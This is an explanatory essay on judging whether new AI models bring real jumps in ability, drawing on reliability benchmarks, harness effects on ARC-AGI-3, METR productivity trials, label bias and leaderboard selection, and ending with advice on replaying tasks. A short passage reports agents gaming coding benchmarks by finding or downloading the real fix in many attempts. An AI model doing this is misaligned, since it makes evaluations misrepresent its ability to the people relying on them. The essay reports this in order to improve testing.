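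Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* with 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A program then checks that it made the right changes and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | Succeeded all 20 times |
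|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 48% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, average success rose by 16 points and the share of fully dependable tasks rose by 10. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, average success fell by 4 points while the share of fully dependable tasks more than doubled. A ranking by average success would therefore place GPT-6 Astra slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol.

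A user could experience that change as a large improvement. Suppose someone has 100 such jobs, each taking 60 minutes by hand and 24 minutes to delegate, and knows which ones each model always completes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, delegating everything saves the most time, 22 hours, while with GPT-6 Astra the most they can save is 28 hours, by delegating only the 47 jobs it always completes. In practice the saving could be larger, because those jobs need less checking.

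Progress looks slower over a longer period. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, even though accuracy improved substantially.

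The gains were also uneven. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better, but they were only slightly more consistent from one attempt to the next. On GAIA, their stated confidence was no more useful for telling successes from failures, which users need to do when deciding which results to check.

Rabanser and colleagues designed the consistency measure to be independent of accuracy. For a task with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², so a model that always fails gets a perfect 1, while one that succeeds four times in five gets 0.36. A model can therefore become much more useful while its consistency score falls. A flat score is not evidence that the number of jobs a user can safely delegate has stayed flat.

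Another experiment measured separately how many problems a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the causes of 90 failures in online services, with three attempts at each. Replacing GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from about a third to 7 or 8%. Average accuracy rose by 16 to 18 points, mostly because the stronger model was more reliable on cases the weaker one could already solve some of the time.

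These studies don't show a smooth rise in reliability, but they don't establish a step change either. Rabanser and colleagues tested models only up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, not GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues tested Astra, but they didn't test enough successive releases to forecast what it should have scored. Tests of short tasks are unlikely to settle the question. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found, across 23,392 attempts, that reliability falls disproportionately as tasks become longer and more complex.

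### When the model stays the same

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. The test consists of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. The score for each level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the model takes, squared, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person earns 1%. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

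That July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

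ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so this jump made no difference to their users. But a developer whose own software discarded the model's reasoning could have immediately got a much better agent by changing the two settings.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses each company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's results with OpenAI's.

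| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official score | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, official score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, official score | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI announced the 99.9% at launch in *GPT-6 Astra*, and many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that the two scores came from different harnesses and admits that its launch coverage left this out. Of the 92-point difference, 55 points remain when both models use the standard harness, and the other 37 come from giving GPT-6 Astra the adapted one. The comparison therefore exaggerated the improvement, which was still very large. The improvement over the best competing model, Claude Opus 5, was smaller because that model had already reached 30.2%.

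The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness. With the adapted harness, it scored only 0.1 points higher because GPT-6 Astra was already close to the maximum, but the cost of the test fell from about $18,800 to $4,100. A customer using the adapted harness would mainly notice the lower cost.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, but the adapted one is closer to what OpenAI's customers use, so neither gives the one correct score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings open to every customer, but not harnesses built for the test. Gains from such harnesses may not carry over to new games. With one hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to a perfect score on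 one game but scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The effect of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before acting, also depends on the harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, scores across six effort levels ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. With the adapted one, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning turned off. In Bi and colleagues' failure-diagnosis tests, more effort added only 2 to 4 points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Someone who changes the model and the effort level on the same day can't tell from the result which change helped.

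A harness can help a model solve more problems or solve them more reliably. Bi and colleagues found that letting GPT-6 Luna investigate over many turns, rather than giving it the evidence all at once, raised the share of cases it solved at least once by 10 or 11 percentage points. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that in engineering simulations, most of the gain from a harness was better reliability on tasks the models could already sometimes solve. Even then, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three.

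A faster or cheaper model can also move a job past the delegation threshold. A model that succeeds 35% of the time at the 60-minute job saves an average of 21 minutes of work. If instructing, waiting and checking take 24 minutes, the user loses 3 minutes on average. If a faster version cuts this time to 18 minutes, the user gains 3. If the price falls by two-thirds, the user can afford three attempts instead of one. This raises a 22% success rate to 52% if the attempts are independent and an automatic check can identify a success. Retrying helps much less if the model fails at the same jobs every time.

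The forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* argues that lower prices help less with very long jobs. If an agent's chance of success halves with every extra hour of work, the number of attempts needed doubles, while a person's cost rises only in proportion to the hours. If each attempt cost a hundredth of a person's wage for the same work, the agent would be cheaper for jobs of up to about 6.6 hours. Halving the agent's price would raise that limit by one hour, but halving its hourly failure risk would roughly double the limit.

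### Telling a threshold from a step in ability

Someone who says that an agent suddenly became useful may be right. If it used to waste 11 minutes per job and now saves 12, their work has changed, whatever the trend lines show. But that doesn't mean the model's underlying ability rose faster than before, or that the next release will bring an equally large change.

A model that finishes the job three times as often has arguably made a leap by definition, since finishing the job is the ability that matters. That description is fair when deciding whether to use the model. For forecasting, it helps to know whether the leap came from a break in the trend or from steady progress passing a threshold, because the two give different expectations for the releases before and after.

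The most informative measurement would be the error rate per step across several releases, with the same harness and settings. In the imaginary series above, the error rate halved with each release, from 6% to 3% to 1.5%, so the forecast for release D was 0.75%. A result near the forecast would mean that success on the 50-step job rose from 47% to 69% through ordinary progress. An error rate of 0.1% would raise success to 95%. That would be a step in ability, because the error rate per step is itself far below the forecast, before its effect compounds over the 50 steps.

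Detecting a change in the error rate per step takes more data than people usually collect. In 1,000 steps, an agent with a 1.5% error rate would make about 15 errors and one with a 0.75% rate would make 7 or 8, a difference that could be due to chance. About 5,000 steps would be enough to tell the two rates apart. Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs, which would also show whether errors accumulate, agents recover from them, or longer tasks are harder in other ways.

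The timing of users' reports is a clue that is easier to gather. If models are improving steadily and passing different users' thresholds for delegating work, people whose work is easy to check should notice a change several releases before people whose mistakes have serious consequences. A step in ability should produce reports from both groups at the same release, including from people who were already delegating. A new harness or a price cut could also make everyone notice at once, so the old model should be tested under the new conditions before anyone attributes the change to the new model.

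By this standard, GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 remains ambiguous. ARC Prize calls the model a "noticeable step-function change", and the 55-point gain with the standard harness shows that the harness can't be the whole explanation. But ARC Prize also observed that leading models tend either to misunderstand how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. A modest improvement in working out the rules could therefore turn many failures into near-perfect scores. To tell whether ability itself jumped, researchers would need to measure how well successive models infer the rules, including in games they lose.

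## How well users' impressions track measured performance

Users' reports can help date a jump only if people can tell how much a tool is helping them. In 2025 METR tested this by asking programmers how much time AI was saving them and comparing their answers with the time their work took.

### Felt speed and measured speed

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who helped maintain large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

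The developers first listed the jobs and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their time and usually recorded their screens. Because they defined each job before the toss, they couldn't skew the results in AI's favor by reserving the easy jobs for it.

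They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. The table also gives the predictions of 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, whom METR had told about the study's design.

| | Effect of AI on working time | A job that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
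| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the developers worked more slowly with AI, but afterwards they believed it had sped them up.

The participants got the direction of AI's effect wrong, but they could tell long jobs from short ones. Their forecasts of how long jobs would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

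One reason may be that the developers could learn little from their own experience. Each did about 15 jobs, roughly half of them with AI, and never did the same job both ways. The jobs ranged from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference would have been almost impossible to notice without pooling everyone's results. Their estimates afterwards were close to their forecasts, as one would expect if they had learned little in between.

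AI may also have made the work easier without making it faster. Some developers said it took less effort. In the screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results or doing nothing. Time spent that way may feel shorter. Becker and colleagues couldn't establish how much this mattered.

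The trial's times came from the developers' own logs, and the researchers could check only some of them against recordings. The participants knew their code exceptionally well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines, which made it harder for AI to help. The slowdown doesn't apply to people starting a small project in 2025, let alone to people using the agents of late 2026.

The trial also tested how people judged their speed with and without AI. It found that experienced professionals can use a tool for many hours and still misjudge its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, in the direction they had expected. The trial didn't compare one model with another, so it can't show that people misjudge new releases.

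### Why METR had to change the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). They submitted more than 800 jobs. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

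METR considers these figures unreliable because the trial was losing the developers and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

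Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten equally long jobs, and AI would cut the time by 10% on five of them and by 60% on the other five. The average saving across all ten is 35%. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Timing the work had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but make it even harder to recruit people who rely on AI.

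*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to estimate what the missing tasks and developers would have added. It arrived at a speed-up of about 20% using values chosen to favour a large effect, and did not present this as a best guess.

METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. Some developers were giving up paid work rather than work without AI, which is evidence of a real change but doesn't measure how much time they saved. People may refuse to give up a tool because it makes work less tiring, and the developers in the first trial were also confident that AI was saving them time.

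### What people hear before they try a model

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectations by giving people the same system under different descriptions. The experiment most like a product launch is in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026), where 48 people used two versions each of a mouse, a keyboard, a search engine and an AI chatbot. The versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new".

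Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". This is the highest figure reported, so the typical effect was probably smaller. People rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher, and they rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than an identical one. The label also had a small effect on performance, as participants missed 9.7% fewer clicks with the "new" mouse. If three-quarters of users say they prefer a new model, and they know which one is new, the label may account for part of that majority.

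Describing a model as better or worse can have a similar effect. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered people a choice between a model with five stars for performance and one with three stars but a better energy rating. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who saw the energy ratings, those who chose the three-star model were less satisfied, with a median of 5.33 against 6.00, and rated its answers lower. The effects were modest (r = 0.26 and 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But people chose their own model, so those who picked the three-star one may already have been harder to please.

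*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by assigning models and descriptions at random. Its 162 participants each read a page about the model they were told they would use, then worked with one of six GPT and Claude models to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny acronyms. A third of the participants read an accurate description. Some of the others read about GPT-5 but used GPT-3.5, or the reverse.

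Before typing any prompts, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people whose model had been undersold. This difference of 0.66 standard deviations means that a random person from the oversold group would give a higher rating than a random person from the undersold group about 68% of the time. For usefulness and ease of use, the difference was 0.43 standard deviations, and the corresponding figure was about 62%.

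Both groups' views became more accurate after the three tasks. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not fully close, though they describe tests only of the ratings before use and the changes afterwards, not of the remaining gap. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description made no significant difference.

People's opinions of the model rose or fell depending on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it. The scores for their finished work did not predict the change. However, GPT-5 assigned those scores, and they agreed only loosely with human judges' ratings, which also agreed only loosely with one another. The study could therefore have missed a weak link between quality and opinion.

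The same model can pleasantly surprise users after a modest announcement and disappoint them after a grand one, which gives a company a reason to be careful about its launch.

Users' expectations of a product don't always match how they perform with it or rate it afterwards. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) told 28 students that an ordinary computer mouse had AI support. The students' ratings of how well they expected to do rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7. But their speed and accuracy barely changed, and their later ratings of workload and usability showed no clear change. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

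In interviews afterwards, several of the same students described a mouse that supposedly had AI support as smoother or faster, and nobody suspected a trick. Enthusiastic descriptions of a new model may therefore be weaker evidence than answers to a fixed set of questions.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found that people who believed an AI was adapting word puzzles to them rated their performance higher but made about as many errors. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some of their 64 laboratory participants that an AI would make them worse at a task and more stressed. Those participants still expected to do better with the AI, and an online study of 95 people confirmed that the warning had little effect on expectations.

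Model names can also influence AI graders. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's writing, and false labels shifted their preferences the most. Gemini gave 60.7% of its votes to ChatGPT's text when that text was labeled as Claude's.

All the experiments with people were short, and the clearest effects appeared before use or in simple preferences. These effects could easily explain part of the excitement on launch day, but they don't explain well why someone would reorganise their work around a model and keep working that way for months.

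### What a blind vote measures

Morabito and colleagues argue that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure voters' expectations. Their experiment can't establish this for Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, because its voters don't know which models they are judging. Each voter types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

The Arena turns these votes into ratings with a formula that allows for the strength of each model's opponents. Leaving ties aside,

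chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 50 points on the leaderboard should win 57% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 100 points should win 64%. Even a model that is clearly ahead will therefore lose many individual comparisons, and someone who tries it on a few questions may not notice that it is better.

A vote between two answers shows which one people liked more for the questions they asked. If both answers are right, or the voter can't tell which is, style may decide the vote. A vote on a single chat is also weak evidence of whether a model can finish a day's programming.

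In August 2024 the Arena's organisers tried to separate style from substance. They added terms to the formula for differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. In simplified form,

log-odds that A wins = difference in strength + b × difference in length + terms for formatting

If b is positive, the longer of two otherwise equal answers tends to win. Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, so the correction can go too far.

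Developers can also tune their models for these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena votes covering 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

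Picking the highest score from many versions of a model inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a rating with a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, enough to raise a predicted win rate from 50% to 53%. If the versions differ in style, a company can also pick the one that voters like best, which may raise the score much more.

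Companies whose models appear in more Arena votes also collect more of the questions people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. They also trained models on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

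That is a large gain on one kind of test, and Singh and colleagues see it as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The study does not show how much each company trained on Arena data. Several of its authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

A better blind rating can still reflect something users care about, since people who want clear, friendly answers may prefer a model tuned to provide them. But the rating doesn't measure how much harder a task the model can do.

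### Complaints that a model has got worse

Users also report sudden declines, often in a model whose name hasn't changed. These complaints are a useful check on users' impressions, because it is sometimes known whether anything changed.

In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), participants used a face-matching system several times and had to say whether the model behind it had changed since the time before. They were slightly more likely to report a change when there had been none (62% of the time) than when the model had changed (57%).

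Yet they rated the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. So people may notice a difference in quality on average without being able to say when a model has changed. The system was much simpler than a modern chatbot, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to one.

Users' complaints that a model has got worse have sometimes been right. In August and early September 2025, many users said this about Claude. Anthropic confirmed in a postmortem that September that three overlapping faults had affected the systems that ran its models. One sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had failed to capture what users were reporting.

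In that case, users collectively detected a problem that the company's tests had missed, but a single complaint was much weaker evidence. Even in that worst hour, the routing fault did not affect 84% of requests to Sonnet 4, so some people who blamed a bad answer on a decline had probably received one that would have been bad anyway. Stray Thai characters are also far easier to recognise than a small loss of reasoning ability.

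A year earlier, users had made similar complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, had run the same programming test on the model repeatedly since its release and found no decline beyond the usual variation between runs. His results count against the claim that the model itself had become worse at programming. They don't rule out a fault in Anthropic's own app, because he tested the model through the interface for developers.

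A model can also seem to decline without changing, because people come to use or judge it differently. After a good first week, they may give it harder jobs or pay more attention to mistakes they had forgiven. Ma and colleagues point to earlier studies of activity trackers, virtual reality and other devices, in which engagement often started high and faded as the novelty wore off.

### Rising scores and no better product

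In March 2025 a co-founder of a startup that used AI to search large programs for security flaws described the opposite mismatch. The company had switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon after Sonnet's release in June 2024 and immediately got much better results. It then tried nearly every major release. Two later versions of Claude brought small improvements, and none of the other models, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference. Founders in other fields told the co-founder much the same.

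OpenAI's o1 came out in that period, and it is the only model that clearly broke the trend on Epoch's general index. This company therefore seems not to have noticed the largest measured jump of recent years.

One explanation the co-founder considered was that developers had trained their models on the test answers. This may have inflated some scores, but it can't easily explain gains on unpublished questions. A search company that kept most of its questions private scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 53% and the previous version at 44%.

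The co-founder thought a mismatch between the tests and the job was more likely to matter. Most benchmarks at the time consisted of short, self-contained problems. The startup's system had to navigate programs too large for the model to read at once, work out what each program was supposed to protect, and find where that protection failed. A model could become much better at competition mathematics without improving at any of these tasks.

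Another obstacle was that customers wanted to hear only about flaws an attacker could exploit in a running product, but models kept reporting possible problems even with detailed instructions, as if a programmer had asked for general comments. A more capable model with the same habit could produce equally annoying reports.

The startup's setup may also have hidden some improvement. Its internal test had started to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so later models may have had little room to score higher. Another security tester saw a similar pattern but suspected that the team's existing prompts, developed for earlier models, were holding back OpenAI's reasoning models. The team hadn't yet developed prompts suited to them.

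The ceiling on the internal test can't be the full explanation, because the startup's developers weren't finding more new bugs either. The report doesn't include scores or how many times the company repeated each test, so we can't tell which of the other causes mattered most. Whatever was holding the models back didn't last, as a year later Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend at exploiting security flaws.

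### Why GPT-5 felt like a small step

Many users were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Yet Epoch AI pointed out that the model's time horizon was 25 times that of GPT-4. GPT-4's had been 36 times that of GPT-3.

The two gains came at nearly the same pace. The 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 5.2 doublings in about 33 months, and the 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 4.6 doublings in about 29 months. Both work out to one doubling about every six months, which Epoch describes as consistent with the long-term trend. These estimates have wide margins of error. METR later revised its tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4. Those revisions would make the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 larger.

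The simplest explanation for the disappointment with GPT-5 is that hardly anyone went straight to it from the original GPT-4. OpenAI had released several better models in between. One of them, o3-pro, scored nearly as high as GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, so people who had used it were right to feel that little had changed when GPT-5 came out.

This explanation doesn't fit people who had been using GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as well. The measured gain was much larger for them, but some were among the loudest critics. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch and restored it for paying customers within days after users protested.

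At launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT used a router, a program that decides whether to send a question to a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had broken down for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Users who complained that day may have judged the product correctly, but their experience was little evidence of how good its best model was.

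High expectations probably contributed too. The name GPT-5 led people to compare its release with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and in Morabito and colleagues' experiment people rated a model lower when it fell short of its description. But nobody ran that experiment with GPT-5 when it launched, so the size of the effect is unknown.

People's reasons for using the model may matter more. Time horizons mainly measure performance on software tasks, but many people wanted conversation or advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) collected more than 1,200 ratings of answers to 50 real requests for advice. The answers came from Reddit users, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost every scale, but they ranked the two about equally for best answer overall, and the difference in expected long-term benefit was not statistically significant.

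There was therefore no improvement for users to notice on this kind of question. Someone who had mainly asked GPT-4o for advice could reasonably find GPT-5 no better, or prefer the old model's manner, while a programmer could give GPT-5 much longer tasks.

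## How to test a reported jump on one's own work

People can't tell from a general score how much a new release will help with their own work. A better test is a replay, which means running the old and new models on the same saved tasks under the same conditions. The tester first writes down the claim, then collects tasks, sets the scoring rules, runs both models, hides the models' names from whoever grades the results, and compares the results task by task.

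### Write down the claim

A testable claim about a new model specifies the work, the measure and the size of the gain, such as "In our usual harness, the new model completes at least 15 percentage points more of our bug repairs on the first attempt." Almost any result would be consistent with "The new model is far better." The specified gain should be large enough to change a decision, for example by passing the delegation threshold.

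Writing down what would refute the claim is just as important. Suppose the measured gain is 4 points. If the 95% interval runs from −2 to 10, the result refutes a claim of 15 points. If it runs from −12 to 20, the test was too small to refute that claim, though people often report such a result as "no difference".

Predictions made in advance are also harder to explain away. Before the experiment in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness. The results suggested the opposite, and the paper reports the failed prediction as one of its main findings.

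To test for a step change, the replay also needs the release before the old model, to show how fast scores were already rising.

### Collect tasks before the release

Collecting test tasks before a launch is safer, because people who choose them afterwards tend to pick the ones where the new model has just impressed them. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) drew their 50 tasks before running any model and removed none afterwards.

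The tasks also have to be hard enough to show a clear difference between models. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, describes a weekend of substantial programming with a preview of that model. When the preview expired, Willison went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. Willison therefore advises people to save tasks that current models fail and try them on later ones, a tip from Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work.

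Saved failures leave room for a new model to improve, but testing on them alone exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a model always solves 30 of 100 tasks, never solves another 30, and solves the other 40 half the time. In one run it will fail about 50 tasks, 20 of them by bad luck. If someone saves those 50 and runs the same model on them again, it will solve about 10. The score rises from 0% to 20% although the model hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean, which means that results selected for being unusually bad tend to be better the next time.

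The remedy is to run both models again and ignore the failure that got the task saved. The old model would then score 20% too, and the apparent gain would disappear. Repeated runs also show which tasks a model fails consistently. After a single failure, its true success rate on a task could still be as high as 95%, but after ten failures in ten attempts it is probably below 26%.

Selection has another effect that fresh runs can't correct for, which Schröder (2026) encountered in *The Frontier Must Grow*. Schröder trained a small Qwen model to predict what short programs would print. The first exam contained 889 programs that the original model had failed in all four of its attempts. On a fresh run, the original model answered 12 of them correctly, while four versions with one round of extra training each answered between 92 and 131 correctly.

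The improvement was much smaller on a new exam of 2,340 programs, which Schröder had not selected based on the original model's failures. The average score rose from 8.3% to 8.7%. Training had probably changed which programs the model got right. The first exam left out nearly everything the original model could do, so it could show almost all of the gains and hardly any of the losses. Two further rounds of training raised the score on the new exam to 16.7%, so those gains were real.

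*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that a test built from one model's failures can be unfairly hard for other models with the same pretrained base.

A good collection therefore includes ordinary work, such as every fifth job whatever its outcome, to estimate the gain. Saved failures belong in a separate group, where they can show that something has become possible. A few control tasks help show whether the gain is targeted.

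The coding company Cursor collects test tasks from ordinary work. It traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which gives both a realistic task and a known solution (Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). The company keeps the requests short and vague because developers write them that way. In one task, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the whole request is an error report and the word "fix". Cursor replaces tasks every few months, and scores are comparable only within one version of the collection.

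### Fix the scoring and run both models

The scoring rules should be final before anyone sees the new model's work. For code, the rules may be a set of tests. For a report, they may be a list of facts that must be right, or the number of minutes an editor needs to make it usable. It also helps to report results on easy and hard tasks separately. HOAi's *How we evaluate AI agents* describes a 91% score that was misleading because it came mostly from easy cases that every model could handle.

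Another problem with a task from past work is that its solution already exists. Lambert reports that one open model searched the project's history for the later fix in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first gave agents internet access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Before a replay, the tester should restore the files to their state before the job, delete later history, and block the web unless the job needs it.

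Both models then need the same instructions, tools, time limits and harness version. If the runs alternate between the models, instead of starting with all the old model's tasks, a temporary problem at the provider will affect both.

Comparing repeat runs of the old model is a useful first step, because the same model can give different results on the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran unchanged coding agents ten times on 500 tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with the models' deliberate randomness turned off. Results on office tasks can vary even more. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

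A second check is to include a model known to be much weaker. If the tasks can't separate it from the old model, they are unlikely to detect a modest improvement in the new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of check and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference.

Several companies now routinely replay their own work. Ada's *Unified Reasoning Engine* describes running thousands of recent customer conversations through a candidate model in tens of minutes to get an overall win rate. HOAi reruns past jobs on the new model with the same context and tools. Asana (2026), a maker of work-management software, built its own benchmarks for choosing models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety, using realistic conversations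 to estimate how often a model will misbehave.

These are companies' accounts of their own methods, so they are better evidence that replay is practical than that its results are right. Jain provides some support for the results, reporting that Cursor's rankings match measurements from live use more closely than public benchmarks do. Cursor still runs live experiments because some work looks correct to a grader but is worse for the developer. Replaying saved conversations is also limited because once the new model gives a different answer, the customer's next saved message may no longer make sense.

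### Hide which model is which

Model names sway people's ratings, so graders shouldn't know which model produced each answer. A colleague can remove the names, shuffle the order separately for each task, and keep the key until all the grades are in. AI graders need the same precautions, but a program that only runs tests doesn't.

Voters on Chatbot Arena, who also judge blind, can reject both answers. That option is worth copying because the better of two answers may still be useless. According to AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), voters rejected both answers in 17 to 20% of contests between leading models before reasoning models arrived, and in about 9% by early 2026. People's questions also changed over that time, so the trend is hard to interpret. Using a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem.

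Graders may still recognise a model by its style. Asking them at the end to guess which model produced each answer shows how well the blinding worked. If they are right 90% of the time, their preferences are weaker evidence than the results of objective checks.

### Compare the models task by task

Suppose an old model and a new model each attempt the same 20 tasks once. Both solve 9, neither solves 6, only the new model solves 4 and only the old model solves 1. The new model scores 65% and the old model 50%, a gain of 15 points.

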